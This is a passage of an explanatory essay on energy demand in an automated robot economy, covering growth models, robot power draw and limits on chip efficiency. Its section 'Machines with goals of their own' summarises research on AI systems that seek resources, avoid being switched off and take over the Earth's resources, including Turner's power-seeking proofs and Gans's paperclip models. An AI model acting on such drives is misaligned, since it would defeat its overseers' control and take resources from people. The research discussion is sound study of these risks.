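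An impatience of 0.10 is high by the usual standards of economics, though Binder points out that a serious risk of war or other catastrophe would have the same effect, because people might not survive to enjoy their savings. Even with this much impatience, owners whose holdings grow at 0.32, when the maximum is 0.59, are reinvesting 54% of what is left after replacing worn-out equipment. Imas considered reinvesting about that share of output unrealistic without many new investment opportunities.

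Other plausible values change the growth rate considerably. With a return of 0.59 and an impatience of 0.10, growth is 0.49 if theta is 1 and about 0.25 if theta is 2. Raising impatience to 0.30 and keeping theta at 1.5 cuts growth to 0.19. Growth would stop only if impatience equaled the return, meaning owners valued goods a year from now at little more than half as much as goods today.

We can't tell from the formula whether demand would ever stop growing, because using a constant theta means assuming that extra goods are always worth something. As people approached satiation, theta would rise. At a theta of 10, an economy with a return of 0.59 would grow by only 5% a year and take 14 years to double. Ramsey allowed for a maximum level of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, beyond which a society has no reason to save.

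Binder's simpler example of an economy that always reinvests half its output raises the same question. Output doubles every 20 months, and so do the goods and services that people receive. After ten years, people would need to find a use for 64 times as much as at the start.

### Competition between owners

Ramsey's rule describes a single planner who has no rivals. Suppose instead that two countries start with equal output and that each could grow at 0.80 a year by reinvesting everything. The first does so, while the second reinvests half and grows at 0.40. The first country produces 2.2 times as much as the second after two years and 55 times as much after ten.

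The sacrifice need not last long. If the first country reinvests everything for two years and then consumes half its output, as its rival does, its people will have consumed more in total than the rival's by the end of the third year. Even a government that cared only about consumption might therefore choose to reinvest heavily at first.

Rivalry between countries could keep demand growing even if every citizen had enough of everything and robots still worked purely as tools. Each country would want to produce more than its rival, so no fixed amount of output would be enough. This would happen only if extra output gave a country some advantage over its rivals and the rivals couldn't agree on a limit. Binder argues that military power still depends on industrial capacity, and that in an economy doubling every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. But most governments now spend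 only a few per cent of national income on their armed forces, despite their rivalries, and a country with nuclear weapons might feel safe with a smaller industry than its neighbour's.

Competition between companies could have a similar effect without any government wanting it. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, the ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2018) argues that companies can grow faster if they keep more of their earnings after paying wages, taxes, interest and dividends and replacing worn-out equipment. Over time, these companies crowd out the others, so a company that paid nothing to any human owner could beat one that paid dividends. Nobody would need to program an AI manager to pursue growth, because the companies that happened to pursue it would be the ones that survived.

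A company of this kind would be hard to classify as either a tool or a machine with its own goals, because it would keep buying energy and equipment without serving any person, even if its software had no goals of its own. Pueyo presents this as a thought experiment in which governments hardly interfere with markets and technology has few limits. Taxes or ownership laws could change the result, and Pueyo favours going further, towards a deliberately smaller economy with more redistribution.

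In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose one such ownership law, under which AI systems would run companies but identifiable people would have to own them. They reason that an AI needs money, energy and above all computing whatever its goal, so the threat of losing these would give it a reason to obey the law. Companies that wasted their resources would fail. This selection favours careful management, which need not mean the fastest possible growth.

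### Leisure, restraint and law

When people grew richer in the past, they used part of the gain to work fewer hours, which held output down. Owners of robots could stop working entirely without reducing output, because the robots would keep working. Wanting more leisure would therefore limit growth only if the owners also lost interest in having more goods.

Owners might also choose restraint because they liked the landscape as it was, as Dyson suggested in his comment on Moore's machines. Binder replies that restraint works only if it is nearly universal. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industry. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the machines, and the temptation to do so would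 remain permanently.

Binder says an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, but at present it would need advanced chips, and TSMC makes nearly all of these using ASML's machines. The governments with influence over those two companies could delay everyone else, at least until other manufacturers caught up. New mines and power stations are also hard to hide. An agreement to limit growth would be difficult to keep, but more feasible than an agreement to limit something anyone could make at home.

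Governments could slow growth without banning anything. Suppose a tax took a third of the return on machines and the government spent the money on consumption. With Binder's apparent values for impatience and theta, growth at emergency use would fall from 0.32 to about 0.20 a year, and the doubling time would rise from 2.2 to 3.5 years. Rival countries would still have an incentive to tax less.

### Machines with goals of their own

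An AI could seek energy without anyone giving it a desire for energy. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that every computation and physical action uses matter, energy, space and time, so having more of them helps with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that staying in operation and acquiring resources would help an AI achieve a wide range of final goals. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, gave the example of a machine that turns the whole Earth into computers to improve its chance of proving a mathematical conjecture.

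The argument applies to a system that plans ahead, can still improve its results with more resources, and can get them without giving up too much. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) formalizes part of this argument mathematically. Turner studied agents that move between situations and collect rewards. A reward function specifies how much each situation is worth to the agent. He proved that, under fairly broad conditions, most possible reward functions make it best for the agent to keep its options open and avoid being switched off. He then extended the result to many agents that don't choose perfectly.

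Turner's result applies to most possible reward functions, but developers don't pick one at random and might choose mostly from the minority that cause no trouble. An agent could also keep its options open without using more and more energy, for example by holding a large reserve of fuel and never burning it.

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans modeled how much an AI would take, using Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. In his model, the AI takes everything if it is stronger than every person and the last unit of resources would still help after it has taken all the others. With today's technology it would leave a good deal, because paperclips require particular metals and equipment. It could research how to make them from other materials, but it would stop when another unit of resources spent on research gained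 it less than one unit in return. Even an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might therefore reach a point where more resources would not help it make more.

Developers could also give the AI a limited goal, such as making a million paperclips. Bostrom replies, and Gans repeats, that the AI could never be completely certain of its count. It might make extra paperclips to be safe or, if the goal were exactly a million, build more and more computers to check. Developers could try to prevent this by telling it to stop once it is 99% certain or by including the cost of resources in its goal.

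Turner tested another kind of limit, a method that rewards an agent for completing its task but penalises it for changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals. For example, an agent that used up a shared supply of material would lose the ability to do other things with it. The method made agents more cautious in simple grid worlds and in more complex simulations based on the Game of Life, a set of rules for patterns of cells. In the complex simulations, the agents still did their intended tasks well. Turner doesn't claim that the method would reliably stop an AI from seeking power. A limit on one developer's machines also wouldn't restrict another developer's.

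Gans suggests that a paperclip-making AI might hold itself back. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that to become powerful enough to take resources from others, it would need one whose goal is to gain power. The paperclip-making AI would have the same difficulty controlling this specialist as people have controlling AI. Once the specialist was stronger than its maker, it would put everything into gaining more power and leave nothing for paperclips. The paperclip-making AI would foresee this and never switch the specialist on.

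This reasoning fails if an AI can increase its own abilities directly, or if it can build a specialist that reliably shares its goal. Earlier in the paper, Gans assumes the AI can build up its own power, and there it takes everything as long as each increase in power gains more resources than it uses. The restraint also applies only to taking resources from others. An AI that put solar panels on unclaimed desert would not need power over anyone.

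### Workers that can be copied

A population can use more and more resources even if each member uses very little. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson applied this idea to "uploads", or copies of human minds that run on computers. Suppose an upload earns $10 an hour and costs $1 an hour to run, including rent for the computer. Whoever makes another one gains $9 an hour, so people keep making them. As the number of uploads grows, competition pushes down their pay until each earns about $1 an hour and making more is no longer profitable.

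The argument is named after Thomas Malthus, who thought that human populations would grow until most people had barely enough to live on. Hanson's version requires that copying is cheap, that one copy can do another's job, and that nobody restricts the number of copies. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), he extended a standard model of economic growth to include machines that can replace human workers. In the extended model, the number of intelligent machines grew so quickly that consumption per mind fell as fast as computer prices, while the economy's growth rate rose at least tenfold.

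The owners of copyable tools receive the profit and decide how many to make. Minds with their own interests might instead copy themselves because they valued having descendants or wanted help with their goals. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that digital minds could multiply as quickly as people or machines could supply the hardware, so a government could not guarantee each one a good income without limiting their number.

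Human populations largely escaped Malthus's prediction because output grew quickly and richer families chose to have fewer children. Most digital minds might make a similar choice, but if 99% of them never copied themselves and the other 1% doubled every year, the copiers would be in the majority within seven years. They could grow this fast only if they got enough computers and electricity, which owners could refuse to sell and governments could ration.

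Hanson argues that copying stops once it is no longer profitable. More expensive electricity would make it stop sooner, while better chips would let it continue longer. The population would expand to use whatever energy and computing it could afford, so its growth would depend on how fast suppliers could add more. If they could add none, as in Korinek's model, a growing machine population could only take a larger share of the existing supply. It is easier to judge from the record of data centres how strongly demand responds when computing becomes cheaper.

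### Competition with people for energy and land

If robots or their owners could outbid other people for energy and land, prices would rise and wages would buy less. Matthew Barnett argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that a huge number of AI workers could push human pay below what it costs to stay alive, because labour would become plentiful while land and other resources stayed scarce. In the model in *AGI Scenarios*, wages fall to what the equivalent machine earns once machines can do every task. The economics writer Noah Smith is more hopeful. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he argues that even if AI were better at everything, its owners would use their limited computing where it earned the most and leave other well-paid work to people, although he accepts that governments might have to limit AI's energy use. The economists Trammell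 and Korinek conclude that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how important natural resources are. People with low wages could still live well if they owned some of the machines or received part of the income through taxes. In an economy many times larger than today's, even a small share might be enough, but Pueyo warns that it would buy very little if competition for land and energy made food expensive.

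## What one robot uses

How strongly robots would compete with people for energy depends partly on how much each robot uses. A robot needs power for its motors and for the AI that controls it, and building it also takes energy.

People's bodies run on 100 watts, but people use far more energy in homes, vehicles, farms and factories. The IEA puts the world's energy consumption at around 450 exajoules a year (an exajoule is a billion billion joules, or 278 terawatt-hours). For a population of about 8.2 billion, that averages 1,700 watts per person, somewhat more than Shulman's round figure of a thousand watts.

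### Moving the body

Binder assumes that a robot body draws about 1 kilowatt. Researchers have measured less in today's humanoids, partly because they mostly test small ones. *X2-N* (2026) describes a 31-kilogram humanoid that can walk or roll on wheels. It drew 74 watts standing still and 128 to 173 watts walking, depending on its speed. Rolling at the same speeds with its knees straight, it drew 94 to 111 watts.

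Much of this power doesn't move anything. The robot drew 74 watts while standing still. Its joints produced less than half a watt of mechanical power, and the rest went to its computer, motor electronics and other equipment. *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1* (Deniz, Vega and colleagues, 2026) reports that a child-sized humanoid drew 135 watts standing at rest, and that moving one arm added at most 27 watts. In one-minute trials for *Stay Seated* (2026), a humanoid drew 111 watts standing and 101 watts sitting on a chair. A robot waiting for work therefore saves little energy unless it switches off its electronics.

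Full-sized humanoids need more power. According to Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*, the company's latest robot has a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery that lasts five hours "at peak performance", an average of 460 watts. When Tesla presented Optimus in 2022, Teslarati reported a battery of the same size and a draw of 100 watts sitting and 500 watts walking briskly. Over eight hours, that battery could supply an average of only 290 watts, so the robot would have to spend much of the day sitting, although the article called the battery perfect for a full day's work.

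Heavy work takes even more power. Boston Dynamics (2026) lists a battery life of four hours for its 90-kilogram Atlas, or two hours with heavy lifting. The company doesn't state the battery's capacity, but says charging takes an hour and a half and requires a 110-volt supply. If the supply is an ordinary American socket, which delivers up to about 2 kilowatts, the battery holds at most about 3 kilowatt-hours. Atlas would then average up to 750 watts in normal use and up to 1.5 kilowatts when lifting. Binder's 1 kilowatt is therefore reasonable for a large robot that works hard, though it is about twice the estimate from Figure's numbers.

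Some published figures are much higher because they describe peak power. *ToddlerBot* (2025) mentions that power supplies for full-scale humanoids often exceed 2 kilowatts, but a supply has to be large enough for the robot's peak demand. The X2-N robot briefly drew 1,019 watts during a slow walk that averaged 133 watts.

Many jobs don't require legs. Universal Robots' arms, which work alongside people, need between 100 and 500 watts, according to the manufacturer's figures in Advanced Manufacturing Madrid's *A collaborative robot consumes the same energy as a household appliance*. The smallest averages 100 watts. These arms are light, and a machine that lifts car bodies would need more.

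Better motors and joints could also reduce the power a robot needs. In simulations for *Humanoid Motion Scripting with Postural Synergies* (2025), human muscles were on average 3.3 times as efficient as a robot's actuators (the motors and gears that move its joints) for the same movements. The simulations ignored contact forces, such as the push of the ground on the feet, so the figure is only a rough guide to what better hardware might save.

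Batteries limit a robot's working time more than its energy use. The IEA finds that some multi-purpose robots run for only one to two hours on a charge. Batteries in industrial robots now hold about 110 watt-hours per kilogram. That would have to roughly double for robots to work as long as a human shift worker, which would take about ten years at today's rate of improvement. Doubling would cover an eight-hour shift only if the robot already runs for four hours, and a robot that runs for two would need four times the current energy density.

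A bigger battery's extra weight offsets some of its benefit because it makes walking take more energy, as Power Electronic Tips points out. At 110 watt-hours per kilogram, a battery with the capacity of Figure's would weigh 21 kilograms. A second one would add about a third to the weight of the robot, which the catalogue Humanoid.Guide lists at 60 kilograms.

Robots can lose less time to charging by swapping batteries. Atlas swaps its own in three minutes, so doing this every four hours would take up just over 1% of its working time. Without a spare, it would spend more than a quarter of its time charging. The IEA warns that swapping raises costs and is practical only in some settings. It would suit a warehouse better than a remote mine.

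### Running the AI

The AI that controls a robot can run in the robot's body, in a data centre or in both. Binder's 30-PFLOP/s server draws about 12 kilowatts, or 0.4 kilowatts per PFLOP/s. If each robot needed 1 PFLOP/s continuously, thirty robots could share one server.

Carlsmith (2020) arrived at the figure of 1 PFLOP/s in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* after consulting more than 30 experts. He mainly estimated how many operations a computer would need to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to do the same tasks. He also looked at artificial systems that do part of the brain's work, such as vision, and at how much computation the laws of physics would allow on the brain's energy supply.

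Carlsmith concluded that 1 PFLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and found estimates from 0.01 to 100 PFLOP/s plausible. With Binder's server, 1 PFLOP/s would draw 400 watts, and the plausible range would run from 4 watts to 40 kilowatts. The brain uses about 20 watts. Carlsmith gave a chance of less than 10% that more than a million PFLOP/s is needed, which would draw over 400 megawatts per robot, the output of a fair-sized power station.

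These estimates assume the right software, which Carlsmith says may be very hard to create. They also leave out memory and the movement of data between chips, either of which could limit a computer's performance. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favored lower estimates. But a robot that stacks boxes might need far less computing than a whole brain.

Some current robots do all their computing on board. According to Humanoid.Guide, Figure's AI model, Helix, runs entirely on two low-power processors inside the robot, so the 460 watts already include the power they use. 1X's home robot, NEO, has a chip rated at up to about 2 PFLOP/s. Another catalogue, Humanoid Hub, lists NEO's battery at 842 watt-hours and its running time at about four hours. The whole robot therefore averages about 210 watts, and its computer must use less than that.

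NEO's chip looks at least four times as efficient as Binder's server, but their ratings aren't comparable. The chip is rated on 4-bit calculations, which are less precise and take less energy than the 8-bit calculations used to rate the server. The chip may also rarely run at full speed. Neither NEO nor Figure's robot can yet do everything a human worker can, so human-level work may need more power than these robots use.

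*Humanoid Factors* (2026) identifies motors and AI processors as the main users of power in a humanoid. It notes that more onboard computing drains the battery and produces heat, while a larger battery or better cooling adds weight. Moving the computing to a data centre avoids these problems, but a robot that trips can't wait for a distant server to reply, so it needs its own computer for balance and other quick reactions. Binder's 1 kilowatt for the body could include the power for this computer, so adding 0.4 kilowatts for a server may count some of the computing twice.

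Developers also have to train the AI model before any robot can use it. Suppose that training takes 100 megawatts for 100 days, or 240 million kilowatt-hours, and that developers repeat it every year. This adds 27 watts to each robot's average if a million robots share the model, and less than 0.03 watts if a billion do. Many robots can use the same training because skills can be copied between them. Boston Dynamics says that once one Atlas learns a task, the rest of a customer's fleet can use it. Training would add much more per robot if developers did more of it as the number of robots grew.

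### Making the robot

A robot's embodied energy, the energy used to make it, is harder to estimate than its power draw. One approach starts from a bill of materials, a list of everything in the robot by weight. *Soft yet Effective Robots via Holistic Co-Design* (2025) describes such a method for carbon emissions, and it also works for energy. The calculation includes scrap and failed parts as well as the materials that end up in the robot, then adds the factory's own energy use and a share of the energy used to make moulds and tools.

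The table applies this method to a hypothetical 60-kilogram humanoid. The weights and the energy per kilogram are rough assumptions.

| Part | Weight (kg) | Energy per kg (kWh) | Total (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 20 | 35 | 700 |
| Aluminium | 15 | 55 | 825 |
| Steel | 12 | 7 | 84 |
| Copper and magnets | 6 | 25 | 150 |
| Plastics | 5 | 25 | 125 |
| Electronics | 2 | 500 | 1,000 |
| All materials and parts | 60 | | about 2,900 |

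The electronics weigh only 2 kilograms but account for a third of the energy, because making chips takes so much. If scrap, shaping the metal and final assembly add another 70%, the robot takes about 5,000 kilowatt-hours to make. A robot that draws 1.4 kilowatts uses that much in five months of continuous work.

Estimating from the price gives a much higher figure. Dividing the world's energy use by its yearly output, roughly $115 trillion, gives about 1.1 kilowatt-hours per dollar. At that rate, Binder's $30,000 robot body represents about 33,000 kilowatt-hours, and its $14,000 share of a server and data centre represents another 15,000. This probably overstates the energy, since part of a robot's price today pays wages, which workers spend on heating their homes and driving their cars. But the bill of materials leaves out the server, the transport of parts and the energy used by the factory's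 suppliers. The true figure is probably between 5,000 and 50,000 kilowatt-hours, a range that includes the 20,000 used in the earlier made-up example.

If robots last ten years and their number stays constant, replacing them takes an average of 0.06 kilowatts per working robot at the low estimate and 0.57 at the high one. If the population doubles every year, construction takes 0.45 to 4.5 kilowatts per robot. At the high estimate, that would be three times the power the robots use to work.

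The ten-year lifetime is also a guess. When engineers made the X2-N robot switch repeatedly between feet and wheels, screws came loose and joints overheated. If humanoids lasted only three years, replacement alone would take between 0.19 and 1.9 kilowatts per robot.

### A billion robots, or ten billion

If each robot uses 1 kilowatt for its body and 0.4 kilowatts for its AI, a billion robots working all the time would draw 1.4 terawatts, or about 12,300 terawatt-hours a year. That is over a third of the world's present electricity use of roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours, and about 25 times what data centres use. Ten billion robots would need about four times today's electricity, nearly as much as the world's total energy use, including fuel for transport and heating.

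The totals depend heavily on the assumptions. The table leaves out the energy used to build the robots and compares the electricity they use with current world electricity use.

| Type of robot | Power per robot | One billion robots | Ten billion robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like NEO, with AI on board | 0.21 kW | 6% | 60% |
| Like Figure's, with AI on board | 0.46 kW | 13% | 1.3 times |
| Binder's assumptions | 1.4 kW | 41% | 4 times |
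| Same body, 10 PFLOP/s | 5 kW | 1.5 times | 15 times |
| Same body, 100 PFLOP/s | 41 kW | 12 times | 120 times |

The first three rows differ mostly because the robots vary in size and in the work they do. The last two depend on how much computing human-level work requires, and better chips would lower both figures.

Owners would have little reason to save electricity at today's prices. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, a 1.4-kilowatt robot uses about $1,000 of electricity a year. If it does the work of four employees who each earn $40,000, that is less than 1% of the value of its work. Even at ten times that price, the robot would be well worth running. A robot that needed 100 PFLOP/s would use about $29,000 of electricity a year, which is still affordable, but its servers would cost $1.4 million. The price of chips would therefore limit the number of such robots long before the price of electricity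 would.

A billion robots is 200 times the present stock of industrial robots. If that stock kept growing at its 2025 rate of 9%, it would reach a billion in about sixty years. The most ambitious forecasts come from people who hope to sell the machines. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla Investor Day* (2023) reported Elon Musk's suggestion that humanoids might eventually outnumber people. His later guess was 20 billion. On Binder's assumptions, that many would use 28 terawatts, about twice the world's total energy use now.

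Manufacturers are far from being able to keep a billion humanoid robots in service. If each robot lasts ten years, they would have to make 100 million a year. Figure says its first production line can make up to 12,000 a year, so this would take more than 8,000 lines of that size.

The robots' own electricity would be only part of the energy their work requires. Making the steel that a robot welds, for example, also takes energy. If each robot does the work of four people, a billion robots would do the work of 4 billion, somewhat more than today's workforce of about 3.6 billion. If their work took as much energy per worker as the present economy uses, it would require roughly 16 terawatts, more than ten times what the robots themselves draw. The multiple could be lower, because some of today's energy goes to homes and private cars, which robots don't need. But Binder's fast-growing economy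 is weighted heavily towards metals, machinery and construction, which take more energy than most other work.

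## How far chips and software can cut energy use

Better chips and software would save the most energy if robots need a great deal of computing. By Binder's figures, a robot would use 1.4 kilowatts, including 0.4 for computing, if human-level work requires 1 PFLOP/s. If it requires 100 PFLOP/s, the robot would use 41 kilowatts, including 40 for computing. Computing has already become far more efficient. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the energy for one calculation at about 100 joules in the 1940s and around a trillionth of a joule in modern AI chips.

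### Where a chip's energy goes

A chip calculates with transistors, microscopic switches joined by wires. To flip a switch, the chip charges the transistor and its wire. When it drains the charge, the energy turns into heat. Each cycle uses C × V² of energy, where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the amount of charge the transistor and wire hold per volt. Transistors also leak a little current when off.

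*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects typical figures for the energy used by CMOS, the technology behind almost all digital chips. The table gives them in femtojoules (fJ), or millionths of a billionth of a joule.

| Step | Energy (fJ) |
|---|---|
| One calculation with 16-bit numbers | about 150 |
| Moving one bit across the chip | 600 |
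| Fetching one bit from the main memory | about 5,000 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000 to 10,000 |

Fetching a 16-bit number from memory takes about 80,000 fJ, more than 500 times as much as calculating with it. To be efficient, a chip has to use each number many times before fetching the next. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip released in 2022, can do about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, or about 700 fJ per operation, but only on work that reuses each number many times.

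Data centres achieve this by answering many users' prompts together, which is harder for a robot with its own computer. Suppose an AI model stores its settings as 8-bit numbers and uses each one for two operations at every step. Fetching the settings takes 20,000 fJ per operation if the model serves one robot, but only 200 fJ if a server runs the same step for 100 robots at once.

### How engineers have saved energy

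Smaller transistors take less energy to switch because they hold less charge, and for decades they also ran at lower voltages. Computers doubled their energy efficiency every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, but only every 2.7 years after that. Transistors now run at about 0.7 volts, and lowering the voltage much further would let more current leak. Wires have improved even less. A centimetre of wire holds about as much charge per volt as it did in 2007, and a modern chip contains kilometres of wire.

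Leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are switched off, would waste far more power without newer transistor designs. Ho and colleagues calculate that a chip with as many transistors as the H100, which draws 700 watts in all, would leak about 520 watts if its transistors were the older, flat kind. Newer transistors have a raised fin that lets the chip shut off the current more completely, and with them the same chip would leak only about a hundredth of a watt.

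Engineers have also shortened the numbers that AI chips multiply. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes roughly 16 times as many small steps as multiplying two 4-bit numbers, and AI models often work almost as well with the shorter ones. But Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) points out that AI chips have already gone from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit or 4-bit ones, which leaves little or no room to shorten them further.

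Specialised chips save energy by using less of it for control. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it can do at once, although a basic 16-bit multiplier needs only about 5,000. The rest handle other number formats, store data and control the computation. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) devote much of the chip to large grids of multipliers, which share their control circuits. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first TPU did 30 times as much work per watt as the graphics chips of its day and 80 times as much as ordinary processors.

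Moving memory closer to the processor shortens the wires between them. Google's second TPU used stacks of fast memory beside the processor, which supplied data 30 times as quickly as the first TPU's memory. Between 2017 and 2025, the peak speed of a TPU rose a hundredfold, but the speed of its memory rose only tenfold. The amount of memory inside each processor grew fourfold, because its circuits have been harder to shrink.

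### How fast chips are improving

Performance per watt is the number of operations per second a chip performs for each watt it draws. The IEA finds that the performance per watt of leading AI chips has improved by roughly 30 to 40% a year over the past decade, though the gains are now slowing. At those rates, it doubles every 2.1 to 2.6 years and rises 14- to 29-fold in ten years.

In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that the energy efficiency of chips was improving by about 40% a year. But it also gave a doubling time of 2.7 years, which corresponds to 29% a year. The lower rate fits Epoch's example better. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, from 2020, which is a gain of 32% a year.

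Google's AI chips improved 15-fold in performance per watt from 2017 to 2025, or 40% a year, when compared on 16-bit numbers. Jouppi and colleagues report a 29-fold gain, or 53% a year, but they rate the 2017 chip on 16-bit numbers and the 2025 chip, Ironwood, on 8-bit ones, which doubles its score. Progress was uneven, as the 2023 chip was only 6% better than the 2021 chip, while Ironwood had 2.8 times the performance per watt of the 2023 chip. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found a slower rate for 32-bit numbers, with AI chips taking three years to double their efficiency, or 26% a year.

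Counting operations can also understate progress, because a chip often waits for data. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The larger figure accounts for memory and the links between chips. NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* advertises up to 50 times as much AI output per megawatt from the company's Blackwell chips as from the H100's generation, but that is a best case for one AI model.

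### Energy per AI task

The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen much faster than the energy needed for a calculation. The IEA estimates that it has recently dropped at least tenfold a year, mostly through software. Developers train small models to imitate large ones and design models so that only part of the model runs for each answer. The agency cites research showing that the computing needed for a given level of language ability halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. With chips improving by 40% a year, the combined gain is fourfold, so running the models more efficiently must account for much of the rest of the tenfold drop.

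In the best-known measurement, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded the power Google's machines drew while answering text prompts to its Gemini assistant. The median prompt used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, one thirty-third as much as a year earlier, which implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. Better models reduced the energy per prompt by a factor of 23, and keeping the machines busier reduced it by a further factor of 1.4.

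AI chips used 58% of the 0.24 watt-hours, ordinary processors and memory 25%, idle machines 10%, and cooling and other overheads 8%. The figure covers only text and leaves out the energy used to train the models, store data, carry the prompt over the internet and run the user's device. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts a 100-word message to a free chatbot at about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy spent on developing the model.

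Google's median may also exaggerate the fall in total energy use. Elsworth and colleagues rank Google's models by their average energy per prompt and report the average for the model that answers the middle prompt. For example, if a small model uses 0.2 watt-hours per prompt and a large one uses 8, raising the small model's share of prompts from 49% to 51% cuts the median 40-fold but cuts the average over all prompts by only 4%. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell how much of the 33-fold fall came from such a shift. In mid-2026 Google was still quoting the comparison, and its total electricity use had risen 37% in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

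*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites a 280-fold fall over about two years in the cost of answers at the level of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. That is about 17-fold a year, but it measures cost in money, not energy use.

AI that runs on the user's own machine is a closer parallel to a robot's onboard computer. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that such systems became 18 times as energy-efficient in 16 months, or nearly ninefold a year. Here chips contributed more than software (5.9-fold against 3.0-fold), because newer chips also finish each answer sooner and so draw power for less time.

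These rates compare similar tasks, but people keep giving AI harder ones. In the IEA's examples, a text answer from a medium-sized model uses 0.05 watt-hours of chip electricity, while an agent that reasons through several steps uses about 50. That thousandfold increase would cancel three years of tenfold annual gains. Robot owners could likewise install a more capable model whenever a cheaper computer allowed it.

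Some savings also can't be repeated for long. If machines are busy 70% of the time, keeping them busy all the time can raise their output by at most 43%. Nobody has worked out the minimum number of operations a human-level mind needs, so the limit for software is much harder to estimate than the limit for chips.

### Cooling and other overheads

Data centres also use electricity for cooling, lighting and converting power. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the part that reaches its computing equipment, so it can't fall below 1.0. The IEA puts the world average at 1.38 in 2025 and projects 1.29 in 2030 and 1.21 in 2035.

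Cutting data centres' power usage effectiveness (their total electricity use divided by that of their computing equipment) from 1.38 to 1.21 would save 12% of the electricity for the same computing. Even reaching 1.0, the lowest possible ratio, would save only 28%, about as much as one year of progress in chips. The largest technology companies' data centres already average 1.13, and Google's average 1.09 (Vahdat and Dean, 2025, *How much energy does Google's AI use?*). Companies' in-house data centres, which are mostly smaller, average 1.89, but much of their cooling is hard to change after construction. A new data centre for robots would probably start near 1.1, so further improvement could save at most a tenth of its electricity.

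PUE counts all the power used inside the servers as useful, including power for the processors and memory that support the AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the AI chips take about 40% of the power in an AI data centre. If they became a hundred times as efficient and nothing else changed, the total would fall by only about 40%. More efficient chips would also need less cooling, so the saving would be larger, but cutting the total a hundredfold would require similar gains in memory and networks.

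### The Landauer limit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. For example, a box with a partition down the middle can store one bit using a single gas molecule, which is on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. To erase the bit, we have to make sure the molecule ends up on the left, wherever it started. We can remove the partition, so that the molecule moves through the whole box, and then push a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half.

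The molecule presses on the piston with a pressure of kT/V. Here T is the temperature, V is the volume, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks by half gives:

**E = kT × ln(V / (V/2)) = kT ln 2**

If we push slowly, the molecule stays at the same temperature and all of this work leaves the box as heat. A method of erasing that used less energy would make it possible to build an engine that turned the heat of its surroundings into unlimited work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. At 300 kelvin, or 27°C, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the factor of ln 2.) One operation on an H100 uses as much energy as erasing about 250 million bits at this limit.

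Refrigerating a chip doesn't lower the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit. At 30 kelvin, the erasure itself takes only a tenth as much energy as at 300 kelvin, but even a perfect refrigerator needs nine joules of work to move each joule of heat into a room at 300 kelvin, so the total is the same.

### Why practical chips stop earlier

Near the Landauer limit, heat would keep flipping transistors at random. Ho and colleagues estimate that a reliable transistor needs roughly 10 to 100 times as much energy. One calculation also takes many transistors. A 4-bit multiplier has about 300, of which perhaps 30 switch each time, and the control circuits could raise that to 3,000. Switching a transistor also means charging a wire. The best future chips might have wires a twentieth as long as today's and run at 0.1 volts, but the industry forecasts much smaller improvements, with voltages of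 about 0.6.

The researchers drew random values from these ranges many times to estimate how efficient a chip could get. Their middle estimate is 4.7 million billion 4-bit operations per joule. That is about 0.2 fJ per operation, some 75,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. If a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, the estimate becomes 3.4 fJ per 16-bit operation, which is 207 times as efficient as the H100. They think progress is equally likely to stop before or after that point. The estimate could be off by about a factor of five either way, so the remaining gain could plausibly be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

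If chips can become at most 207 times as energy-efficient as the H100, which was released in 2022, improving by 40% a year from then would bring them to that limit in 2038. At 30% a year, they would reach it in 2042. If the limit is only 40 times, they would reach it in 2033 at 40% a year.

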